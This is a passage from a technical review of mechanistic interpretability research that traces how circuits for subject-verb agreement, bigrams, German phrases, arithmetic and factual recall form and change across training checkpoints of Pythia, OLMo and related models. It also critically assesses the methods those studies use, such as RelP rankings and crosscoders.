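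The layer 15 heads took the information almost entirely from the subject, whereas at the end of training the layer 13 head also took some from the preposition, with about half as much effect as from the subject. Layer 15 is the model's last layer (counting from 0), while neurons in two later layers can act on the output of a head in layer 13. That could explain why the leading head moved to an earlier layer in this model, though in the 410M runs it moved earlier three times and later twice.

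### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final checkpoint of Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues built a small circuit partly by hand. They started with 21 neurons that looked important and removed three whose loss made little difference. The result has three parts:

- Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, are strongly active on plural nouns and close to inactive on singular nouns and on words that aren't nouns.
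- Head 7 in layer 13 carries the signal to the last word before the verb. A single direction out of the 256 in the head's output accounts for essentially all of its effect on agreement.
- Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 act on the verb. Three raise the right form. The other five work against it, and removing them widens the agreement gap by 25%.

The circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Yao and colleagues also tested the same head with every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, and found that this larger circuit was 83% necessary and 88% sufficient. The smaller circuit also works on sentences it was not built from. It was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, and it did about as well on sentences with relative clauses. It largely failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where its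 sufficiency fell to 42%. The last eight neurons may therefore work only directly after a noun.

These figures mostly reflect the head, which alone is 67% necessary and 68% sufficient. Adding the 18 neurons raises necessity by only 11 percentage points and sufficiency by 15. Without the head, it takes about 31 subject neurons from the ranked list to reach 50%, so the ten in this circuit would probably fall short by themselves. The small circuit is better evidence that agreement information passes through a single head than that only a handful of neurons on either side of it are needed.

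### What ten runs add

Nine of the ten 410M runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 runs to the Pythia family. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and how documents are shuffled and packed into training sequences, so a difference between two runs could come from either. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes the runs as sharing their data order, but van der Wal and colleagues, who trained them, state that it differs.

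All ten runs learned agreement at much the same time, by 4.2 billion tokens. Other abilities also emerge at similar times across runs. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia 14M separates the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In all nine seeds they tested, this attention rose most between 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found that previous-token heads emerged with similar regularity in four Pythia sizes, at around 2 billion tokens. Pythia's checkpoints are widely spaced in this period, which may make the runs look more alike than they are.

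The location of the heads varied much more. The head with the strongest attention to the deciding word was in layer 3 in about half of Rivière and Trott's seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. In the 410M runs, the leading agreement head at the end of training was anywhere from layer 16 to layer 23. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small models with different seeds and looked for matching attention patterns. Matches were poorest in the middle layers and improved when training included weight decay. The agreement heads are mostly later than the middle layers, but even when two models have similar heads in the same layer, they may not use them for the same task.

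Neurons are even harder to match across runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five runs of GPT-2 small and found that only about 5% of neurons behaved much like some neuron in another run. So it makes sense to compare how many agreement neurons each seed has, not which neurons they are.

Within each run, the set of top three heads also changed between 4.2 billion tokens and the end of training. This change can be minor, because the third head may do very little. In Pythia 1B, the third-ranked head scored only 7% at the earlier checkpoint and 6% at the later one. A better measure is whether the top head changed, which happened in Pythia 1B and in six of the ten 410M runs. The top head stayed the same in the other four, so a change is common but not necessary for learning agreement.

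Rivière and Trott saw a similar change in Pythia 14M and called it "passing the baton". Disabling one head in layer 3 did more harm early in training, while disabling its neighbour did more harm later.

The models' predictions developed differently from their heads. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much predictions differed between seeds at each checkpoint. Up to about 0.5 billion tokens, the predictions grew more alike as all the models learned how common each word is. This may be why every model in the agreement study preferred singular verbs at first. Between 0.5 and 4.2 billion tokens, the predictions diverged sharply as the models began to use context. The models also learned agreement during this period.

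After that, the predictions slowly became more alike again, especially in the larger models, but the positions of the agreement heads did not. The leading heads were spread over layers 17 to 23 at 4.2 billion tokens and over layers 16 to 23 by the end of training. Two runs can therefore become more similar in their predictions without converging on the same layers for the same task.

### Two runs that rebuilt their circuits

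Van der Wal and colleagues identified only two runs, seeds 3 and 4, as outliers. Both had sudden spikes in the training loss and ended with lower benchmark scores than the rest. In both runs, the agreement circuit was rebuilt after the spikes began.

In seed 3, the neuron count jumped at about 174 billion tokens, although the model could still do agreement. The count then fell back to 30, but none of these neurons were among the 12 in the circuit at 105 billion tokens. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to do agreement at about 258 billion tokens and had to relearn it. It ended with 255 neurons, only one of which was among the 35 it had before. Yao and colleagues think training ended before the circuit could shrink again. This is plausible because only about 42 billion tokens remained, and the circuit had also been slow to shrink the first time, with 160 neurons at 38 billion tokens.

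The slow start did not predict the later loss spikes. Seed 5, which had no spikes, was just as slow, with 178 neurons at the same point, and seed 3 had shrunk its circuit as quickly as most. However, Van der Wal and colleagues found that summary statistics of the weights departed from the normal pattern long before the benchmark scores fell.

These accidents help distinguish the circuit from the particular neurons in it. A model can lose nearly all of its agreement neurons, develop others, and again go through a stage with many neurons. Two runs are too few to establish how often this happens, but they make it unlikely that agreement depends on the neurons the model first used for it.

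### A smaller circuit or a better ranking?

$k_{50}$ can fall even if the circuit doesn't shrink. Suppose the same 30 neurons accounted for most of the agreement behavior all along, but RelP ranked them at scattered positions in the top 500 at the early checkpoint and at the top of the list later. $k_{50}$ would fall from hundreds to about 30 without any change in the circuit.

In a related check, Yao and colleagues took the 1,024 highest-ranked neurons across all positions in Pythia 1B, together with the main heads, and measured how much the top 16 neurons contribute.

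| | 4.2 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity of the heads and 1,024 neurons | 89% | 98% |
| Sufficiency of the heads and 1,024 neurons | 93% | 99% |
| Top 16 neurons' share of the necessity the 1,024 add to the heads | 12% | 52% |
| Top 16 neurons' share of the sufficiency the 1,024 add to the heads | 18% | 65% |

The large pool covers nearly the whole effect at both checkpoints, so RelP isn't missing the important neurons early on. A second version of the score, which also counts effects that pass through later MLP blocks, gave similar shares. But neither result shows that the order within the pool is right, and $k_{50}$ depends on that order. The ranking agreed with integrated gradients, a more thorough method, on 44 of the top 50 neurons, but the researchers report that comparison only for the final checkpoint, where the ranking was least in doubt.

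The missing test would measure the necessity and sufficiency of each of the 1,024 neurons and rank them by their effects. It would take about an hour per checkpoint, since Yao and colleagues report that one measurement takes one to two seconds on a single graphics processor. Because neurons can matter in combination, a second test should start from the full pool and repeatedly remove the neuron that matters least. If about 30 well-chosen neurons are enough at 4.2 billion tokens, the circuit was small from the start, but if no set of that size comes close, it did shrink during training.

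Until then, it seems most likely that the work became concentrated in fewer neurons, though perhaps by less than the fall from 555 to 31 suggests. The strongest subject neuron's RelP score rose from about 2% of the agreement gap to 11%, which also suggests concentration, but that score comes from the method in question. "Shrinking" may still be the wrong word, because $k_{50}$ falls when a few neurons grow stronger, even if all the others keep contributing. At the end of training, the neurons outside the top 16 still provided between a third and a half of the pool's contribution.

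### The scaffold hypothesis

Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit arises partly by chance, from features that happen to be useful for agreement, and then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised circuit. The overlap between checkpoints gives this some support. In Pythia 1B, all 21 neurons in the circuit at 38 billion tokens were already in the larger circuit at 17 billion, and 18 remained at the end of training. The gradual change of route also fits, because the new head took over a signal that existing neurons already produced.

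The overlap is weaker at the start, when a scaffold should matter most. In the eight regular 410M runs, typically only about 60% of the neurons in the circuit at 10.5 billion tokens had been in the much larger circuit at 4.2 billion.

Overlap shows that the late circuit developed from the early one, but not that it needed the early one to form. The early circuit is a scaffold only if the late one could not have formed without it, or would have formed more slowly. Researchers could test this by disabling the two early heads of Pythia 1B from the start of training and checking whether the head in layer 13 still develops the same function, and when. If it did so on time, the early circuit would be a predecessor but not a scaffold. The two outlier runs suggest that no particular set of neurons is indispensable, but they don't rule out a scaffold, since a new and equally large circuit may have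 served as one the second time.

Yao and colleagues also compare their result to grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later learns a rule that works on new ones. In both cases, a sparse circuit replaces a diffuse one. But in grokking, performance on new examples improves late, whereas these models did well on the test sentences from 4.2 billion tokens on, though they later got slightly worse. The comparison would be stronger if the early circuit failed on constructions that the late one handles, such as relative clauses, but Yao and colleagues tested those only on the final circuit.

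Evidence from a code model supports the finding that concentration grows, but not that the set of neurons stays stable. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for", through 2 trillion tokens of training in OpenCoder 1.5B, and identified the 5% of neurons that responded most to each. For the 16 elements where grammar constrains the next token, the loss stopped improving within the first 84 billion tokens. But the extra damage from removing the current top 5% of neurons instead of a random set kept growing, from 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens to 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end.

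Yet the set of neurons never settled for any of the 169 elements. Only 14% of the neurons in the final set had been in the set at 84 billion tokens, and removing the old set did no clearly greater damage than removing random neurons. Wilam compared every change with the difference between two versions of the same test, so noise in the selection does not explain the turnover. Yao and colleagues have no such baseline.

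Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies choose neurons. Wilam's sets have more than 7,000 members, chosen by how they respond rather than by their effect on the output, so a few dozen important neurons could persist even if most of the set changes. The learning rate may also contribute, because it stayed constant in OpenCoder's main run but declined for most of Pythia's, and smaller updates change neurons less. In a branch of the OpenCoder run where the learning rate declined, turnover slowed for all 169 elements, but the developers changed the training text at the same time, so either change could be the cause.

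## Factual recall, word sequences and arithmetic across checkpoints

Researchers can recognise many attention heads by where they attend, but MLP blocks have no attention pattern. To learn what a block or a neuron does, researchers have to see which inputs activate it or what the model can no longer do without it. This makes it harder to tell when an ability that relies mainly on MLP blocks forms. Besides subject-verb agreement, researchers have followed four such abilities through training: predicting a word from the one before it, completing German phrases, arithmetic, and recalling facts.

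### Predicting a word from the one before it

A bigram model predicts the next token from the current token alone, using counts of which tokens followed it in a collection of text. After "San", it gives "Francisco" a high probability. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for a small set of weights in Pythia and GPT-2 models that makes the same predictions as a bigram model when every other weight is set to zero.

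They keep the weights fixed and learn a mask $M$, which gives each weight a number between 0 and 1, by minimising

$$\mathrm{Loss}(M) = \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\ \text{model masked by } M\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

The first term is small when the masked model agrees with the bigram model. The second is proportional to the average value of the mask, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer weights in place. The search gradually pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1. The mask does not cover the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output), so these always stay in place.

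In the fully trained Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those the mask covers, is enough to approximate the bigram model. Each token's surprisal (its negative log probability) under this subnetwork correlates at 0.96 with its surprisal under the bigram model. Removing these weights from the full model makes it repeat a single common token, while removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model has almost no effect.

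Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints. The full model's predictions were closest to bigram predictions very early, then moved away from them as the model began to use more context. The subnetwork's match to bigram predictions kept improving for over 2,000 more steps and peaked around step 4,000, or 8.4 billion tokens. At that point, 500,000 weights reached a correlation of 0.949, compared with 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model later reuses some of these weights for subtler predictions. Judging by the model's output alone would put the end of bigram learning thousands of steps too early.

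It is much harder to say when the subnetwork first appeared, because the search finds one almost anywhere. These are the correlations for Pythia 1B with no penalty on size:

| What the search had to work with | Correlation with bigram model |
|---|---|
| Trained layers, trained embeddings | 0.987 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 0.986 |
| Random layers, random embeddings | 0.896 |
| Trained embeddings, all layers removed | 0.628 |

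With trained embeddings, random layers do as well as trained ones, so a search over 805 million weights can apparently build a bigram predictor from random weights. The rise over training may therefore mostly reflect improving embeddings. Chang and Bergen report the combination of random layers and trained embeddings only without the size penalty, so trained layers might still have an advantage when the search is limited to keeping 500,000 weights. The ablation is better evidence that the model uses the subnetwork, but Chang and Bergen ran it only on finished models. Running it at every checkpoint would show when the model began to depend on these weights.

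The subnetwork's location is no better a sign of learning. The first MLP block contained more of the subnetwork than any other part of the model at every checkpoint, including step 0, when all the weights were random.

### A neuron for German

Pythia 70M has a neuron, number 669 in layer 3, that is active on German text and mostly inactive on English. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed this neuron through training in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. In the finished model, it directly raises the probability of common German tokens and enables neurons in later layers to complete particular German word sequences. Those later neurons respond to the start of a sequence, but they complete it properly only if the German neuron is active.

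The researchers measured three things at each checkpoint:

- How well the neuron's activity separates German from English, as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.
- The model's loss on 189 German trigrams, which are sequences of three tokens.
- How much the loss rises when they hold the neuron at its average value on English text.

They number the checkpoints without giving steps or tokens. The conversion below assumes that they count Pythia's 154 checkpoints from zero, which fits their remark that the first big change coincided with the warm-up, the opening phase of training when the learning rate rises.

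| Checkpoint | Likely tokens seen (billions) | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | The model learns nearly all the trigrams, and the German neuron begins to form |
| 13 | 6.3 | The neuron's F1 score reaches 0.90 |
| 20 | 21 | Ablating the neuron raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 42 | F1 reaches 0.97; until about here, ablation hardly affects the trigrams |
| 100 | 189 | Ablating the neuron raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

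The model learned to complete the trigrams long before the end of training, without relying on the neuron. By the end, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on those trigrams. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning one that connects existing parts that are already useful separately.

Such a circuit forms in stages. The trigrams formed at about 1 billion tokens and the neuron between 1 and 6 billion. The connection between them grew gradually from about 42 billion tokens, so its date depends on how much dependence a researcher requires before counting them as connected. Giving a date for each part and a curve for the connection is more informative than giving one date for the whole circuit.

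The 189 trigrams exaggerate the growth somewhat, because the researchers chose trigrams that depend heavily on the neuron. The rise from 0.4% to over 10% on ordinary German text does not have this selection bias.

Another possible objection is that the model had many German neurons early on, so removing one may have done little harm because the others still carried the information. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that separated the two languages well at some point in training, most of them around checkpoint 10. But most of the 229 no longer did so by checkpoint 15, well before the trigrams began to depend on neuron 669, so spare detectors can explain the small effect of removal only during the first few billion tokens. The early trigrams could still have used language information spread thinly over many neurons. Removing all such information at once would test this.

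It's unclear why the connection forms, since the model doesn't get better at predicting the trigrams when it does. Quirke and colleagues speculate that it keeps the neurons for a German phrase from responding to unrelated text. Such text can partly activate these neurons because a model represents more features than it has neurons. Requiring the German neuron to be active as well would prevent this. The benefit would then appear on other text, which the trigram loss doesn't measure. A direct test would count how often the phrase neurons respond to English before and after the connection forms.

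Later studies found other circuits that reuse existing parts. For example, Yao and colleagues saw plural neurons switch to a new attention head. The labelling circuit that Gao and Gao studied in OLMo-2 1B may be a closer parallel. As with the German phrases, the model acquired an ability, in this case copying labels, long before it learned when not to use it.

### Rules of thumb for arithmetic

The arithmetic circuit also combines many neurons, each of which responds to a simple condition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) worked out how models complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =":

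1. A few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the last position.
2. Neurons in the middle and later MLP blocks respond to patterns in this information. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, for example, and others respond when a number is even.
3. Many of these neurons slightly raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern. The right answer, 158, gets support from several of them at once and comes out on top.

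Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To decide whether a neuron implements a certain heuristic, they compare the prompts that fit the heuristic with an equal number of prompts on which the neuron is most active. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also consider how much the neuron promotes the correct answer. The neuron passes if the two sets overlap by at least 60%. In Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator passed for at least one heuristic.

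They then examined Pythia 6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 (48 billion tokens) to the end of training (300 billion tokens). The share of the final model's heuristic neurons that already had their final heuristic rose gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons shared with the final model accounted for an average of 79% of what all heuristic neurons contributed. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fitted a prompt cut accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, while removing random heuristic neurons reduced it far less.

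This is good evidence that the model relied on heuristics from 48 billion tokens onwards, but it does not show when they formed. Nikankin and colleagues began at step 23,000 because it was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so the heuristics could have formed at any time before that. They conclude that the mechanism emerged steadily and did not replace another one, but they can rule out a replacement only during the period they examined. For example, the model might have got a few common sums right at 20 billion tokens by memorising them, and the study would have missed this.

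The gradual rise is also weak evidence of how individual neurons change. If each neuron acquired its heuristic abruptly but at a different time, the average over thousands of neurons would still rise smoothly. Plotting the overlap scores of single neurons would distinguish abrupt from gradual change, although checkpoints 21 billion tokens apart may be too widely spaced for this.

The timing also doesn't carry over to other models. Li and Subramani found that OLMo-2 1B was still near chance on addition through most of its main training stage, even after training on far more text than Pythia 6.9B was trained on in total.

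### Tracing the recall of facts

To complete "Canada has the capital city of", a model needs a stored fact and a way to retrieve it. Earlier research on fully trained models suggests that MLP blocks in the early and middle layers add information about Canada to the vector at "Canada", and that attention heads in later layers extract the relevant attribute, here the capital.

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) follows this process in OLMo 7B, an AI2 model with 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. It uses 40 checkpoints, spaced about 21 billion tokens apart between 20 and 838 billion, and the final model at 2.73 trillion. The test set has 160 facts of ten kinds, such as capitals, official languages and film directors.

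They find the circuit by tracing information flow routes. The method starts from the model's output at one token and scores how much each component contributed to that output. It ignores components that score below a threshold, then repeats the step for the rest until it reaches the input. This gives a separate circuit for every token. The method doesn't require altering the sentence or removing components from the model, so it takes little enough computation to run on 40 checkpoints of a large model. But it measures only how much a component contributes, not whether the model needs it. It also doesn't work on Pythia, where the attention heads and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel, so researchers can't compare the results directly with most of the studies above.

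Hakimi and colleagues then give each component a role according to how often it appears in these circuits. For a component $c$ and a choice of tokens $T$, the score is

$$s_c(T) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\frac{1}{|T(f)|}\sum_{t\in T(f)} c_{ft}$$

where $F$ is a set of facts, $T(f)$ contains the chosen tokens in the sentence for fact $f$, and $c_{ft}$ is 1 if the component is in the circuit for token $t$ and 0 otherwise. A head takes the first role in this table for which its score exceeds 0.1:

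| Role | Tokens that count | Heads at 20 billion tokens | Heads in final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All tokens in all sentences | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | Subjects and answers, such as "Canada" and "Ottawa" | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | Answers for one kind of fact, such as capitals | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | The answer to a single fact | 11 | 99 |
| None | – | 911 | 601 |

The share of heads with a role grew from 11% to 41% during training. General heads fell from 83% to 55% of these active heads, and Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on general heads and specialises later. But the number of general heads more than doubled, so the model acquired both general and specialised heads over the same period.

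The study does not show when the recall circuit formed either, because the model could already recall some facts before the period the study covers. At 20 billion training tokens, the correct official language was already among the model's top ten predictions for every country tested.

### When the facts themselves arrive

The model learned different kinds of facts at different times. It needed 104 billion training tokens to rank the right answer first in 80% of cases for the seven kinds that Hakimi and colleagues call location-based (which also include sports and languages). It needed 293 billion to do the same for authors, company heads and film directors.

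Hakimi and colleagues attribute the delay to the larger number of prominent people who could be the answer. Their word counts suggest a simpler explanation. The subjects and answers in the location-based facts appear on average about 92,000 times in a large collection of text, compared with about 2,000 times for those in the facts about people. The model may have needed more training before the rarer names had appeared often enough in its data. Comparing common and rare names within one kind of fact would separate the two explanations.

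They also chose only facts that the final model answers correctly with a probability above 75%. Accuracy therefore had to end near 100%, and the test could not detect facts that the model answered correctly earlier in training but not at the end.

### Do MLP blocks change less than heads?

Hakimi and colleagues found that attention heads often changed roles, while MLP blocks were much more stable. From one checkpoint to the next, 95% of general heads, 72% of relation-answer heads and 48% of answer-specific heads kept their role. Another 29% of answer-specific heads no longer had any role.

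Much of this turnover could be noise. If an answer is one token long, a head becomes answer-specific by appearing in a single circuit. If it also appears in a circuit for another fact of the same kind, that is usually enough to make it a relation-answer head. Between 419 and 838 billion tokens, heads without a role became answer-specific 427 times, and answer-specific heads lost their role 402 times. One would expect the two counts to be similar if many heads were near the threshold.

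As further evidence of turnover, Hakimi and colleagues note that the answer-specific heads in the final model had an overlap of only 0.2 with those at the previous checkpoint. But that checkpoint comes 1.9 trillion tokens earlier, a gap of more than two thirds of the training run, so the low overlap doesn't show how quickly the heads changed.

The roles are also nested, so a head that becomes more active everywhere will move from answer-specific to relation-answer to general, even if it keeps doing the same thing. This could explain why specialised heads tended to become more general.

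The threshold for MLP blocks was 0.9, compared with 0.1 for heads. At first, nearly all 32 blocks were general. Many switched to relation-answer roles at around 146 to 167 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80%, and from the middle layers onwards there were almost no other changes. A block could have made this switch by falling from 91% of all tokens to 89%, as long as it stayed above 90% on the answers to one kind of fact. With a threshold of 0.1, every block would probably have been general throughout.

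Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a block may look general because it contains so many neurons. A block can contribute to nearly every token while the neurons inside it that make the contribution change, as Yao and colleagues saw with the agreement neurons. The blocks' stability is therefore weak evidence that the stored facts, or the neurons that hold them, stay where they are.

### New facts in a trained model

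Inventing facts makes it easier to control when a model learns them. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued training four pretrained models (TinyLlama, Phi-1.5 and two sizes of GPT-2) on short biographies of 50,000 people. Each biography gave a birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. Four fifths of the people were fictional, and the rest were real celebrities with invented details. The biographies total only about 10 million tokens, and the models went through them between 7 and 25 times.

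After each pass, Ou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the circuit that completes sentences such as "Liora Shane Driscoll lives in the city of". They measured how evenly importance is spread over the circuit's connections, using the entropy formula that underlies Xu's diversity measure. The entropy falls as a few connections come to dominate. In all four models it fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The turning point came after seven passes in GPT-2 small, four in GPT-2 medium, and one in the other two, which is between 10 and 70 million tokens. Ou and colleagues describe this as a shift from forming the circuit to optimising it.

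The distinction has some causal support in GPT-2 small. When each list of connections was held fixed and run with the weights from each stage of training, lists from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than earlier ones. However, the circuit in this model is large, containing 8,000 of its 32,491 connections. A turning point after one pass is also hard to distinguish from the initial disruption of switching to a new kind of text.

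They also conclude that circuits develop from deep to shallow layers. Heads in the middle and later layers first learn to extract the attribute, and then the lower layers store richer information about the person. The evidence for the first step is that "mover heads" became more common in the middle and later layers before the turning point. Ou and colleagues inferred the second step from the fact that performance kept improving after the list of connections had settled, and did not measure the change in the lower layers directly.

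Even if this order is right, the recall circuit may not form in the same order during pretraining. A pretrained GPT-2 can already represent names, interpret a phrase like "lives in the city of" and recall facts about real people. Its lower layers may change late because they have less left to learn. In a model that starts from random weights, the lower layers must first learn to represent a person. Pretraining also mixes each fact with billions of tokens on other subjects instead of repeating a small set of biographies.

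The rise in mover heads may not show that new heads formed. Ou and colleagues count a head as a mover if the name contributes at least ten times as much to the answer through that head as the relation words do. At the start, the model has stored nothing about an invented person, so a head that already moves facts about real people would fail this test. Once the model had stored something about the new person, the same head would pass without having changed. Scoring the same heads before the extra training, on facts the model had already learned, would show whether the new facts needed new heads or only gave existing heads something to retrieve.

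## Methods that look for change without naming a circuit first

The studies so far all began with something researchers already knew to look for, such as a type of head, a task or a neuron that responds to German. Pattern scores and circuit searches would miss an unknown circuit that a model relied on for its first 50 billion tokens and then dropped, because nobody would have written a test for it.

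Some researchers therefore look for a change first and then try to identify what changed. They examine the model's internal activity, the shape of the loss around its weights, or the loss on individual examples.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A model represents more features than it has neurons, so a feature such as "plural noun" usually corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity rather than to one neuron. Researchers find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. But if they train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, each one learns its own dictionary, and it is hard to match entries across checkpoints.

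A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Let $a_t(x)$ be the layer's activity on token $x$ at checkpoint $t$. The crosscoder combines the activity from all checkpoints into one list of feature strengths $f(x)$, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activity from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t\,a_t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a_t(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_{i,t} + c_t$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero, $d_{i,t}$ is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and the matrices $E_t$ and the offsets $b$ and $c_t$ are learned. Training minimises

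$$\sum_t \lVert a_t(x) - \hat a_t(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_t \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_{i,t}\rVert\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the number of features in use, where $\Omega$ increases with a feature's contribution and $\lambda_s$ sets the penalty's strength. If a feature isn't useful at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards zero. The length of $d_{i,t}$ therefore measures how strongly feature $i$ is present at checkpoint $t$.

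Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders with dictionaries of up to 98,304 features on a middle layer of Pythia 160M and of Pythia 6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. To check that the length of a feature's direction is a fair measure of its presence, they also trained classifiers to detect each feature in the activity of each checkpoint. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the lengths, so features with longer directions were generally easier to detect.

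### Most features form at about 2 billion tokens

Some features exist in the random starting weights and slowly fade during training. Most others begin to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Even features that exist both before and after this point turn nearly perpendicular to their old directions, and then change direction slowly.

Before step 1,000, the model mainly learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Ge and colleagues found that its predictions quickly came to match these statistics, and its loss fell to about the level that the statistics alone would allow. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports the same order in the models' outputs, with the influence of single-word frequency rising first and then giving way to that of five-word sequences.

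Most of the new features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Eleven checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that forms at that step can last for at most 66% of all checkpoints. Most features formed at that step must persist almost to the end of training. Other studies, by contrast, found turnover among heads and neurons, so a feature can apparently persist while the components that compute it change.

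More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 random features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.31, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity. Some features appeared abruptly, while others grew over much of training.

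Ge and colleagues connected features with behaviour by estimating how much each feature contributes to subject-verb agreement in Pythia 160M, on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first. Features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, came later, and different ones were the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few tens of features disrupted performance on the task, and keeping only a few tens recovered it.

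### Which features matter at which checkpoint

A feature can be present without contributing to a task, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025, *Crosscoding Through Time*) compare a feature's effect on the task at different checkpoints rather than its length. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three models of about a billion parameters (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM), usually with three checkpoints at a time.

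The indirect effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$, written $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$, is how much the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one drops when the feature is set to zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimate it with integrated gradients. The Relative Indirect Effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

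These are some of the features that mattered for agreement in Pythia 1B:

| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Importance shifts from detectors for particular words and fragments to detectors for grammatical classes. The shift continues after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy has levelled off by then. The preposition feature is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that, in the same model, neurons at the preposition became important for agreement only after the model had learned the task.

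Early in the training of BLOOM, a multilingual model, features were often specific to one language. For example, one feature responded to the main verb of a sentence only in English. By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their top ten agreement features than they had at 6 or 55 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared detected punctuation and brackets.

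The Relative Indirect Effect has three limitations. It is a share, so a feature with a tiny effect can score as high as one with a large effect, which is why Bayazit and colleagues first select the features with the largest effects. It also ignores sign, so a feature that hurts the task at one checkpoint and helps at another appears to do the same thing at both. And with only three checkpoints, it cannot show exactly when a feature formed. A share of 0.99 at 286 billion tokens means only that the feature became important some time after 4 billion.

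### Why a new feature is not yet a new circuit

A feature is something the model represents at one layer. A circuit also includes the components that compute the feature and those that use it, and these components can form earlier or later than the feature does.

For example, Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder to find induction features in Pythia 6.9B, which respond to the second "A" in a sequence A B ... A B and help predict "B". Most of these features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 21 to 210 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt, who scored heads in the same model, found induction heads at around 2 billion tokens, so the features appeared 10 to 100 times later than the heads that should produce them. This may be because the crosscoder covers only one of the model's 32 layers, or because a general ability to copy might not need separate features for the sequences it copies.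 Dating the induction circuit by these features would put it far too late. Features for the preceding token appeared at 2 to 10 billion tokens, much closer to when the heads formed.

A circuit can also change while some of the features it uses stay stable. When the signal for agreement moved from a head in layer 15 of Pythia 1B to one in layer 13, many of the neurons that detect plurals stayed the same. A crosscoder on a middle layer would show a stable plural feature but not the move between heads.

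A feature can also be in place before the model's output reflects it. In *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the crosscoder covers the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into logits. In three Pythia models, this matrix reorganised between about 1 and 3.4 billion training tokens. At 2.1 billion tokens, Pythia 1B still ranked "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the unembedding from the end of training to the same vector, the result was "are", so the vector already contained the information needed to choose the correct verb.

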